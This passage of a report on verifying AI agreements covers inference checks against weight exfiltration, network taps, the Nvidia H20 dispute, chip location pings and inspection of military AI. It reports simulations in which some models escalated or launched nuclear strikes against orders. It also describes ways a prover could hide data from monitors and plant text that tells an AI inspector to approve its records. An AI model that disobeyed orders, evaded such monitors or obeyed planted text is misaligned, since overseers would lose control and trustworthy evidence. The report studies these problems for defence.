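A chatbot's random choice of words is easier to handle. The prover records the seed, the number that determines those choices, and the auditing computers use the same one. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg and colleagues combined this with a test of how highly the model ranked each chosen token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a prover could hide a message of less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The model chooses from 151,936 tokens, or about 17 bits' worth, so the hidden capacity is about

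$$0.005\times17\approx0.1\ \text{bits per token}.$$

Multiplying this by 2,000 tokens a second and 200,000 GPUs gives the 40 million bits a second in the table. Without the test, the prover could send more than 200 times as much.

If the false-alarm rate applies to each token separately, an audit of 3,000 honest answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce about 300 false alarms. The verifier would have to set a threshold for alarms, and a careful cheat could try to stay below it.

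*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen and colleagues, is another statistical test that, like Rinberg and colleagues' method, tolerates small differences. It saves time by having the model read the finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it again token by token. According to the draft, it can reveal whether a provider used a more coarsely rounded version of the model than the one it declared.

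Other researchers try to remove the differences altogether. Verde fixes the order of the additions and uses 32-bit numbers to get identical results from several kinds of Nvidia GPU. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that gives the same result however many requests the GPU handles together. DeepSeek claims this slows the model very little. The claim is some evidence because V4 is a large commercial model, but a treaty would also have to cover developers with different software.

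Cankaya's own approach would let developers keep most of their software. The prover would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The prover would also have to avoid calculations whose result depends on which part of a chip finishes first. An emulator on a different machine could then use the record to add the numbers in the original order and get exactly the same result.

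He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, using an emulator he had not yet optimized for speed. Speed matters less when the verifier checks only a small sample. Keeping the emulator up to date could be harder, since developers often change their software and a new type of chip may round differently.

Exact results matter inside the auditing environment too. Its three clusters have different hardware, so without a common order of additions, they could produce different results and trigger an investigation even if no one had cheated. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the gateway could add just enough noise to the model's likelihoods to mask the rounding differences. This would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds, but the gateway would have to take part in generating every token.

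### What engineers have built and tested

The basic parts of a network tap are already for sale. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers sell fibre splitters in large numbers and that taps in stock-trading networks can handle 800 gigabits a second or more. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But these taps work for an owner who trusts them, so their record is evidence that taps can be fast and reliable, not that they would be secure if used between enemies.

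Cankaya and colleagues tested their gateway only as a software simulation. It processed about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have used a programmable network switch to build a device that cleans packet headers at the full speed of such a link. The draft calls for fixed circuits instead, because they are harder to tamper with. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

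The engineering company Amodo Design has compared different kinds of tap and is studying whether splitters can work on the fastest links inside a data centre. A splitter diverts some of the light, which may leave the receiver too little to read the signal correctly.

Amodo has also begun experiments on wiping memory, which the draft treats as an optional check. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at short notice. If the machine returns them in time from its own memory, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole unit would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives hours. The machine could also pass by fetching the data from a neighbour, which takes one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from its own memory. As far as Cankaya knew when he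 wrote the draft, nobody had shown that a network probe could detect the difference.

The closest precedent he found for the auditing environment is TrustGuard, an academic project in which a small device repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting a result out. Researchers tested the design in simulation and built a prototype of the device from 3,543 lines of hardware code, which might be few enough to prove correct mathematically. But TrustGuard relies on one trusted device, whereas the MIRI design needs several computers whose owners distrust one another.

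Some of the checks would also require judgement. Software can compare a model with an approved list, but it can't as easily tell whether an answer helped someone commit fraud. Cankaya suggests using AI models as inspectors. In one demonstration, Hausenloy and Li had Claude judge from a machine's power use, memory and temperature whether it was training or serving a model. But in an audit, a dishonest prover could plant text in its records telling the AI inspector to approve them.

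### Training, and the draft's other open questions

Chatbot requests are easier to check than large training runs because a few hundred chips can handle them on their own. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange updates at every step, over internal networks that carry far more data than the links to customers. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap those internal networks. Hashing everything on them would probably cost too much, so the draft proposes tapping a random sample of the links. This approach depends partly on Amodo's work on splitters.

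Repeating the computation may be less of an obstacle. A step that took 16,384 GPUs one second would take 64 similar GPUs at least 256 seconds, so 3,000 sampled steps would take about nine days, which would be manageable for a run that lasts months. The auditing environment would also need the full state of the model before each sampled step, and the verifier would need evidence that the state came from the cluster.

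The design may do more against secret training on chips meant to serve customers. If repeated runs reproduce all outgoing traffic, there is no easy way to send out a secretly trained model. This requires almost everything the chips send, including file transfers and maintenance commands, to be reproducible from what they received. Cankaya asks engineers how realistic that is.

His other open questions are mostly practical. He doesn't yet know how to install the equipment securely or how to power it, since a power line can carry signals. If two computers disagree, the verifier needs an alarm that the prover can't silence. An auditing environment at every data centre would keep all records on site, but each environment would be another place where secrets could leak to the verifier. A shared facility would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets there.

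He considers it unrealistic to protect the hardware with seals alone in the near future. Cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the equipment, the cables and everyone who entered, and inspectors would take randomly chosen parts away for examination. This would require a large foreign presence, although the system is meant to reduce what foreigners see. The draft also leaves undeclared data centres to other methods.

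The hardest question may be how to respond to a failed check, which could mean cheating, a faulty chip or a software error. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses too many, the prover can pass off cheating as a fault. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what honest errors look like, and agreeing on a series of increasingly thorough investigations. Neither step would help much if the prover could make its cheating look exactly like an ordinary fault.

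By December 2026, Cankaya had described this version of the draft as outdated because he had underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be practical. Such proofs could make the sealed room unnecessary. The verifier's machines would then never handle the prover's secrets, which would remove the tightest part of the leak budget. He also saw promise in less intrusive ways of gathering evidence than network taps. The verifier would still need some such evidence to show what the rest of the chips were doing.

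## The H20 dispute: can the United States and China trust the same hardware?

Cankaya designed his system for governments that will not trust a processor the other side has made. China showed this distrust publicly in the summer of 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025).

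### The summons of July 2025

The United States tries to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, but smugglers get them there through other countries. On 15 May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to make smuggling easier to detect. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on advanced chips before export, as Legis1 explains. The Senate version would also require exporters to report quickly if a chip turned up in the wrong place or someone had tampered with it. The department could add further security mechanisms later, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, so a foreign buyer couldn't know what its chips might eventually have to do.

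The United States restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025 (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*). It allowed them again about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, according to Fortune (2025).

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China called in Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which gave two main grounds: that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia to submit proof,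 according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

Caixin took the regulator to mean that the H20 already contained these functions. But the regulator's grounds show only that Americans wanted such functions and that some thought them possible. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, also said "if" when discussing the damage a real backdoor would do to Nvidia, and he called the summons normal international practice.

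Nvidia denied the allegations in an early August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any secret control built into a chip is a weakness that hackers will find. His example was the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while keeping a way to read them. Researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with it. Gülen (2025), in *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip “back doors” for China*, reported that Nvidia repeated the denial later that month.

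Nvidia's denial is only its word, but it is hard to see what proof would have satisfied the regulator. As the prover, Nvidia had to show that something was absent from a chip with billions of parts. The most convincing evidence would have been the full design, which is among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. Even the design might not have been enough, because a factory can sabotage a chip without changing its layout.

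The timing suggests that the regulator may have had motives besides security. It acted just after the United States had again allowed sales of the H20, when a warning to Chinese buyers would have had the most effect. The security concern may still be sincere, since a government that relies on foreign chips has good reason to worry about who else controls them.

### The bill and the sales since then

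Lawmakers had begun to soften the bill before the summons. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a location mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, so the mechanism no longer had to be part of the chip.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March anyway, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

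By then the bill also accepted periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled audit. Chemical weapons inspectors face the same problem when a host country has five days' notice.

The industry may have overstated its public doubts about chip tracking. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator had good grounds to think tracking was possible, but his account is not evidence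 that the H20 had a tracking feature.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

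The chip trade had shrunk in the meantime. The Trump administration had allowed some sales to China of the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20, but by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it there. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Eastland does not say how much of that, if any, came from the H20.

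American politicians had also come to distrust Nvidia. Senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about its compliance with export controls, amid allegations of Chinese espionage involving the company. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Both governments therefore had doubts about Nvidia, whose signature would make an attestation believable.

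### What a location check reveals

The toughest option in the bill is a ping. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time $t$ that this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the distance $d$ to the chip in kilometres is at most

$$d\le\frac{300\,t}{2},$$

with $t$ in milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, unless somebody has stolen its signing key and answers from another machine.

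CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes pings as the most robust and practical method when physical inspections back them up. But it says location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a declared data centre from a secret one in the next town, which an arms control inspector would need to do.

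The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is mostly right for the ping alone. The reply contains a signature and no weights, data or customer messages, and a location accurate to 20 miles is too coarse to reveal an address. However, the software that sends the ping may collect much more.

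Nvidia has built such software. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that it would be optional and would estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The program cannot disable a chip or change how it works, according to Nvidia's description in TechSpot. Nvidia now offers owners of its data-centre chips a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia says collects data on every chip's power use, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and errors.

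Owners want these figures to find faulty equipment. The figures are also similar to those Hausenloy and Li gave Claude when it judged whether a machine was training or serving a model. An American company that received them continuously from a Chinese data centre could learn when a large training run started, how many chips it used and when it failed. A treaty inspector would want much the same information, so a device that could show China's compliance would also be useful for spying, even if it worked exactly as advertised.

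### What the owner can inspect and what it must trust

In its 2025 blog post, Nvidia drew a line between optional software that the user controls and controls hardwired into a chip. It accepted the software, comparing the hardware to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Fleet Intelligence has parts on both sides of a similar line:

| Part | What the owner can check | What the owner must take on trust |
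|---|---|---|
| Monitoring program | Its source code and samples of the data it collects | What Nvidia does with the data afterwards |
| Daily integrity check | Whether the chip passed | Nvidia's list of correct values and its checking service |
| The chip | The measurements it signs | That the measurements leave nothing out |

The monitoring program can read the machine's settings but not change them. A suspicious owner could run it on an isolated computer, study what it tries to send and block everything else. This would answer much of the Chinese complaint about tracking, as far as the program is concerned. The complaint about remote shutdown would remain, because a hidden switch would be in the chip rather than in the program, whose code anyone can read. The integrity check also doesn't cover the Hopper generation, which includes the H20.

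Customers who can inspect a program may still not be free to refuse it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence to combat smuggling, but it gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Eastland reports that the software can track processors for American government audits. Sixteen months after the summons, a tool that Nvidia had introduced as optional was becoming mandatory for some foreign customers. The Chinese regulator had not shown that the H20 contained such a function, but it had guessed fairly well where American policy was heading.

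A treaty would need something between the two kinds of function in Nvidia's blog post. The verifier can't rely on a monitoring device that the owner can secretly switch off or alter, and an owner who can't inspect the device has to assume it has hidden harmful functions. In a chemical weapons inspection, the host can examine the inspectors' instrument before use but can't change it. An AI chip is far too complicated to examine this way. A separate device that only measures power or hashes traffic would be a better candidate, and would be easier to keep off the internet.

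CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by the Commerce Department run the system, to avoid conflicts of interest. This makes sense for enforcing American export controls, but Beijing would hardly regard an organisation certified by the American government as neutral. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for, and suggests that these could also help monitor future international agreements. The technology might well carry over, but its origin in export controls would be a handicap. Export controls monitor China's use of American chips, whereas a treaty would require the United States to accept the same devices in its own data centres.

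### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing sells evidence about what AI chips are doing. Its *Confidential Computing & TEEs* describes an "AI Passport", which the company issues after an enclave attests to hashes of the model's weights, the safety checks, the surrounding software and the settings. Lucid also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which country a chip is in, according to *Lucid Computing*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The page invites researchers to study how the certificates fail and which of their guarantees hold on real networks, so both questions are still open.

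Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out a more demanding project. The company plans to fit two servers, with 16 H100s between them, with equipment to check three claims:

- where the chips are, with a small control board that starts before the server does, checks its built-in software and gives the server an identity that it can't easily fake;
- how the operator uses them, by comparing a signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic;
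- which model is loaded, with enclaves on the processor and the GPU.

A separate computer inside the cluster compares all this evidence and issues a signed receipt. It does not keep a copy of the traffic, so it stores much less secret material than Cankaya's design, but nobody can later recompute the work from the traffic. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation.

The servers are in a government-funded research institute that uses them for real work. The institute also leads the attempts to break the system, and Lucid does not see its test plan in advance. The attackers will try to swap memory chips, forge attestations, falsify power readings and smuggle data out through hidden channels. Both sides agree beforehand to publish the results, including failures.

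Few systems in this field have faced attackers like this, and Lucid deserves credit for letting somebody else choose the attacks. But it has published a plan for 18 months of work, and as of December 2026 there seem to be no independent results. Its targets are also modest for a treaty. Lucid will accept an error of up to 10% when it estimates computation from power use. On a site with 100,000 chips, such an error in the prover's favour could hide the work of about 10,000 of them. Lucid itself says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it can't detect undeclared chips.

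A good result from a European institute would not settle the H20 dispute. Beijing would learn only that European attackers had failed, and the evidence about the loaded model would still come from enclaves that American companies designed. Lucid reduces this problem by combining several kinds of evidence, so that no single component has to be trustworthy.

### Research that both countries could trust

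Twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere took up the problem in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. They draw on past cooperation to examine how broad goals for AI could become claims that each country can check. They regard oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Of the methods covered so far, Anthropic's embedded evaluators would probably count as oversight, FlashProve as proof, and enclaves and network taps as infrastructure.

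The H20 dispute is mainly a problem for verification that relies on shared infrastructure, because both countries would have to trust whoever made the equipment. Proofs largely avoid this problem, because a Chinese verifier could check an American company's proof on a Chinese computer, and vice versa.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese scholar Dong Ting writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. She wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and doesn't want the developer to be the only one who holds them. Her opinion is not Chinese policy, but it shows that distrust of American chips need not mean opposition to verification. Verifiers would still need some equipment to account for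 chips the proofs don't cover.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust, but they are cautious about how soon this might happen. The methods differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both sides accept will take more research and testing, and talks with governments and industry. An earlier paper with some of the same authors, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), identified verification as a suitable subject for joint research.

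Joint testing would address the H20 problem fairly directly. If Chinese engineers had months to attack a device and could choose random samples from the production line, their government would no longer have to rely on a company's denial. American engineers would do the same, and neither side would need to bring a valuable model to the laboratory. But an engineer who finds a flaw may help his government more by keeping quiet about it. The temptation would be strong with a widely used chip such as Nvidia's, because the same flaw might give access to thousands of the rival's data centres. A simple device built only for verification would be safer to test jointly, since a flaw in it would be of little use elsewhere, though a government that planned to cheat would still have a reason to hide what it had found.

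## Inspecting military AI: what states would have to expose

Even if the United States and China agreed on equipment, they would still have to settle whether inspectors could use it on military work. Existing AI law mostly excludes military work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. Arms control can't easily do the same, because rivals worry most about each other's armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, makes no exception for military bases.

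### What a military would want to hide

A state would want to hide which models its armed forces use, what it uses them for, how much computing power they get and where they fail.

Military suppliers often work with commercial AI companies. Anduril has partnered with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. If an opponent learned which model a military tool uses, it might be able to obtain a closely related model and practise on that, looking for inputs that cause errors.

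The list of tasks would show how much a state leaves to machines. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American command strategy in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information to help commanders decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and control. The amount of computing power would show what a military considers important, and a sudden rise could reveal an operation. It could also reveal weakness, and Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection might expose a state that has been bluffing about its power.

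A military system's failures are probably the most dangerous thing for a state to reveal. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles because its satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. An opponent who knew about that flaw would have known when Soviet warnings were unreliable.

Military models are harder to test than commercial ones. A company can usually show an evaluator a test score as long as its weights stay secret. But if a test shows that a military model behaves erratically in a crisis, that result is a military secret, even if the test protects everything else.

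### Verifying what a military model will do

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that arms control has so far relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Their example is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from a missile to tell which kind it was. (Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, while Help Net Security mentions only an identical first stage.)

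Inspectors of a military AI system would have to verify that it lacked the abilities states had agreed were dangerous, would not escalate a conflict and would obey an order to hold fire. Instruments outside the computer can't measure any of this. Two models of the same size can draw the same power yet behave quite differently. Inspecting the weights wouldn't be conclusive either, because researchers can't yet infer a model's intentions from them in a way other experts would accept.

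Inspectors can use power readings and chip counts to estimate how much computing a military does, but they have no physical signal of how its models would behave in a war.

Fujimoto and Benz cite two sets of simulations to show why behaviour matters. In the first, five models, including GPT-4, played military or foreign-policy decision-makers. All escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. In the second, which used 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. These were general-purpose models in invented crises, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that armed forces would use, but better evidence of how hard verification would be. If a model escalated in one crisis out of 1,000, inspectors would need about 3,000 realistic simulations for a 95% chance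 of seeing it at least once.

Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which weights, code, training data and logs they would share for inspection, with privacy protections. They also propose monitoring computing power for military AI only, which would exempt civilian developers. This proposal depends on their hypothesis that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, which they say researchers still need to test.

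The hypothesis is doubtful for narrow military uses, because small-scale AI may often be enough for them, as Baker and colleagues note. A program that recognises tanks from a drone has to run on the drone's own small computer, so its computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The hypothesis seems more plausible for large models that help plan a campaign. But if inspectors monitored only military computing, a state could train such a model in a civilian data centre and give the army the finished weights.

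### Why weapons are harder to check than data centres

Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". They consider four things a state might try to prove about a weapon:

- **The AI can't fire it.** Inspectors would have to examine the electronics of every weapon of that type, and almost any detail of the design could help an enemy develop countermeasures. A state could also let a distant computer give the order to fire, though an enemy might be able to jam the signal.
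- **Its computer is too weak for full autonomy.** Inspectors could check its processing power, memory and electricity supply. But software keeps getting more efficient, so a computer that is too weak today may be powerful enough in a few years.
- **It contains an approved model.** The owner could install a different model after the inspection. The approved model would also need protection from an enemy who captured the weapon. The necessary hardware does not seem to exist, and Harack and colleagues estimate very roughly that it might take several years to develop.
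- **Its owner used it lawfully.** The weapon could log what it did, and the owner could commit to the logs straight away and open them after the war. This needs no speculative technology, but a program can't easily judge whether an attack was lawful, and human judges would learn about military operations.

Even the commitments could reveal the size of the fleet if each weapon produced one every day. A state could avoid this by combining them into a single commitment.

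A data centre is much easier to inspect than a weapon because it stays in one place and an inspector learns little by walking past a rack of AI chips. A close look at a new weapon may reveal a lot, so Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment.

The political barriers to inspecting weapons are real but can be overcome. The Soviet Union let inspectors take neutron readings from its missiles because the instrument gave them only narrow information. An AI weapon is harder to inspect, mainly because an update can change its behaviour overnight without changing anything an inspector could measure from outside. Governments also don't seem close to accepting such inspections. According to Harack and colleagues, states mostly apply their own interpretations of the rules on autonomous weapons and show other countries very little of how they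 do it.

The advantage of data centres is also limited, because it comes from the building and not from the work inside. A model that chooses targets is just as secret in a data centre as in a drone. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that rules on using models are generally harder to verify than rules on developing them, partly because inspectors need more sensitive information. They also cite the slowness of proving a model's answers, though this reason has become weaker since FlashProve. The case for data centres is therefore strongest for large training runs, which need not involve current military operations.

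Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces that want to keep the location of their chips secret could put small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal each container. Its owner would then move it to a secret place, and it would keep transmitting confirmation that nobody had opened it. States could agree to train models only at large, known sites and to use the containers only for running finished models. If the agreement collapsed, an attack on the known sites would hold back future models but leave the containers working, so neither side could expect to disarm the other by striking first.

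A container's reports could still reveal its location. A verifier could set off small earthquakes or electromagnetic pulses in several places and compare when the container's sensors registered them. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Broken chips are also a problem, because the owner would have to leave them broken or bring the container back for another inspection. Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative.

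### Three ways to treat military work in a shared data centre

Many military models may run in the same data centres as civilian ones. An agreement could exempt the military work, check it the same way as civilian work, or limit its computing power without inspecting the work itself.

| Treatment of military work | What a cheat could hide | What an honest state would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | Anything that fits into the exempt share | The size of the share and any changes to it |
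| Check it like civilian work | Violations that the sample misses or a program can't recognise | Verdicts, total traffic and anything that leaks during the check |
| Cap its computing power | Anything that fits under the cap | The cap and, if meters run continuously, when the military is busy |

**An exemption** protects the content of military work completely, but it leaves a lot of room for cheating. If a state could exempt a tenth of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, and each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the exempt part could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B in about 110 days. Harack and colleagues suggest limiting the number of exemptions and perhaps reducing them over time. They also warn that the size and frequency of exemptions could reveal how much of a state's computing power goes to military AI. A state could hide this by always claiming its full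 allowance and filling the spare capacity with civilian work, but the verifier would then have to accept that a tenth of the site would always be closed to inspection.

Scher and Thiergart discuss a safer kind of exemption, for clusters too small for a large training run. Inspectors could check the number and type of chips without asking what the chips are used for. This exemption protects military secrets well, but it becomes less safe as developers get better at training one model across many small sites.

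**Checking military work like civilian work** would mean hashing all the traffic and recomputing a random sample in a sealed room. The main advantage is that the state doesn't have to tell the verifier which work is military. The other two options require the state to label it, and the label alone is useful to a spy. If military and civilian requests pass through the same network tap, the verifier sees only one stream of hashes.

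The verifier can still see how many hashes arrive and when. If the army had its own group of chips with its own tap, the verifier could notice a surge in activity even though every message stayed secret. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests giving verifiers temporary access to sample workloads to learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are harmless. With enough practice, they might also learn to recognise military patterns. Mixing military work with other work, or sending hashes at a constant rate, would make this harder.

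The sealed room is also a greater risk for military secrets than for commercial ones. A position anywhere on Earth, accurate to a 10-metre square, takes only about 42 bits to describe. A leak far too slow to steal a model could therefore reveal the location of a missile launcher. Harack and colleagues suggest letting states delay verification. This would help if the launcher had moved by then, but it would also give a state that was cheating more time before anyone noticed.

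This option works well only for rules that a program can apply. Harack and colleagues point out that someone defending a network and someone attacking it can send the same request. A program that saw only the request and the answer could not distinguish the two. As with civilian traffic, random sampling would also probably miss a few forbidden requests.

**A cap** reveals no content, and the verifier can enforce it by counting chips. It restricts training much more than use. With a cap of 1,000 H100s, the training run in the example above would take about three years. But at 2,000 tokens a second per chip, those chips could generate about 170 billion tokens a day, enough for extensive intelligence analysis or planning. They could also retrain a finished 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of weapons data in roughly ten minutes.

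A power meter would be a weaker way to enforce the cap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes that the operator controls the chips' speed, number format and idle power, while the verifier sees only the total power draw. An operator could therefore get more work out of the same electricity, for example by using less precise numbers. The verifier also can't use the meter to confirm that any declared work took place.

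A continuous meter of chip use could also expose an honest state's military activity. If its armed forces normally used 2,000 chips and suddenly used 8,000, the verifier would know that something was happening without reading any messages. To hide this, the state would have to keep all 8,000 chips busy all the time. In a shared data centre, civilian work could use the spare chips, but the armed forces would have to interrupt civilian customers whenever they needed them back.

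Limiting the connections between chips might work better than limiting the number of chips, because large training runs need fast connections and many military uses of a finished model don't. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would let an international agency restrict these connections, as well as the chips' speed and memory bandwidth, to separate permitted use from forbidden training. Inspectors could check the cables without learning what passed through them. But quick retraining on a few chips would still be possible, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the limit.

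The draft would also require the owner to switch off any AI chips whose use the agency could not verify well enough. Armed forces are unlikely to accept this for systems they rely on in a war. They could move the work to chips they had not declared, which none of the three options would cover.

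## Would better privacy technology make an agreement possible?

Armed forces that refuse to switch off their AI chips may be protecting a secret, or may just want to keep using the chips. Better privacy technology could help only in the first case. Yet some writers on AI hope that states would agree to limit or monitor AI if they could check compliance without exposing secrets. If these writers are right, the lack of adequate privacy technology is what prevents an agreement.

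The claim has two parts. The first is that, in Coe and Vaynman's notation, $\tau_{\min}>\tau_{\max}$ today, meaning that enough inspection to deter cheating would expose more than a deal is worth. The second is that this is the only obstacle, so a deal would follow once better tools had raised $\tau_{\max}$ to $\tau_{\min}$. The evidence for the first part is much better than the evidence for the second.

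### The case for the claim

Countries agreed on nuclear limits "largely because of technology", according to the Center for Humane Technology's introduction to a podcast episode, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (2026). In the episode's transcript, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of the seismic network that monitors the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That network can detect far smaller underground explosions than the instruments of 1963 could. But the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force, so technology can make a treaty easier to verify without making governments ratify it.

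Harack applies a similar argument to AI. If the United States and China agreed to a treaty, he writes, private computation would let each verify the other's compliance without giving up its own secrets. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it against a determined attack by a great power. To protect state secrets, he would combine commitments with a very secure data centre that both sides oversee, which would take a few years to develop. He also sees commercial demand for such tools, because a company could reduce its compliance costs by using one system to show that it follows corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements.

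Harack assumes that both countries already want a treaty, so his argument supports only the first part of the claim. Harack and colleagues are similarly careful in their longer report, writing that the political feasibility of agreements "can hinge on their verifiability".

The Institute for Progress wants the American government to speed up the development of verification technology before anyone knows whether it will be needed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. They aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automated its own development in a dangerous way. Verification is one of their seven policy areas, because it would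 enable agreements between governments that distrust each other. Another is diplomacy, where they want to keep the option of cooperation open. This is a good argument for developing verification tools as a precaution, but it isn't evidence that better tools would bring about an agreement.

Fist and Khan's group also doubts that all the relevant information is very secret. Most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general measures of technical progress, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. The group makes an exception for new breakthroughs. If the group is right, states could exchange some useful information without any privacy technology.

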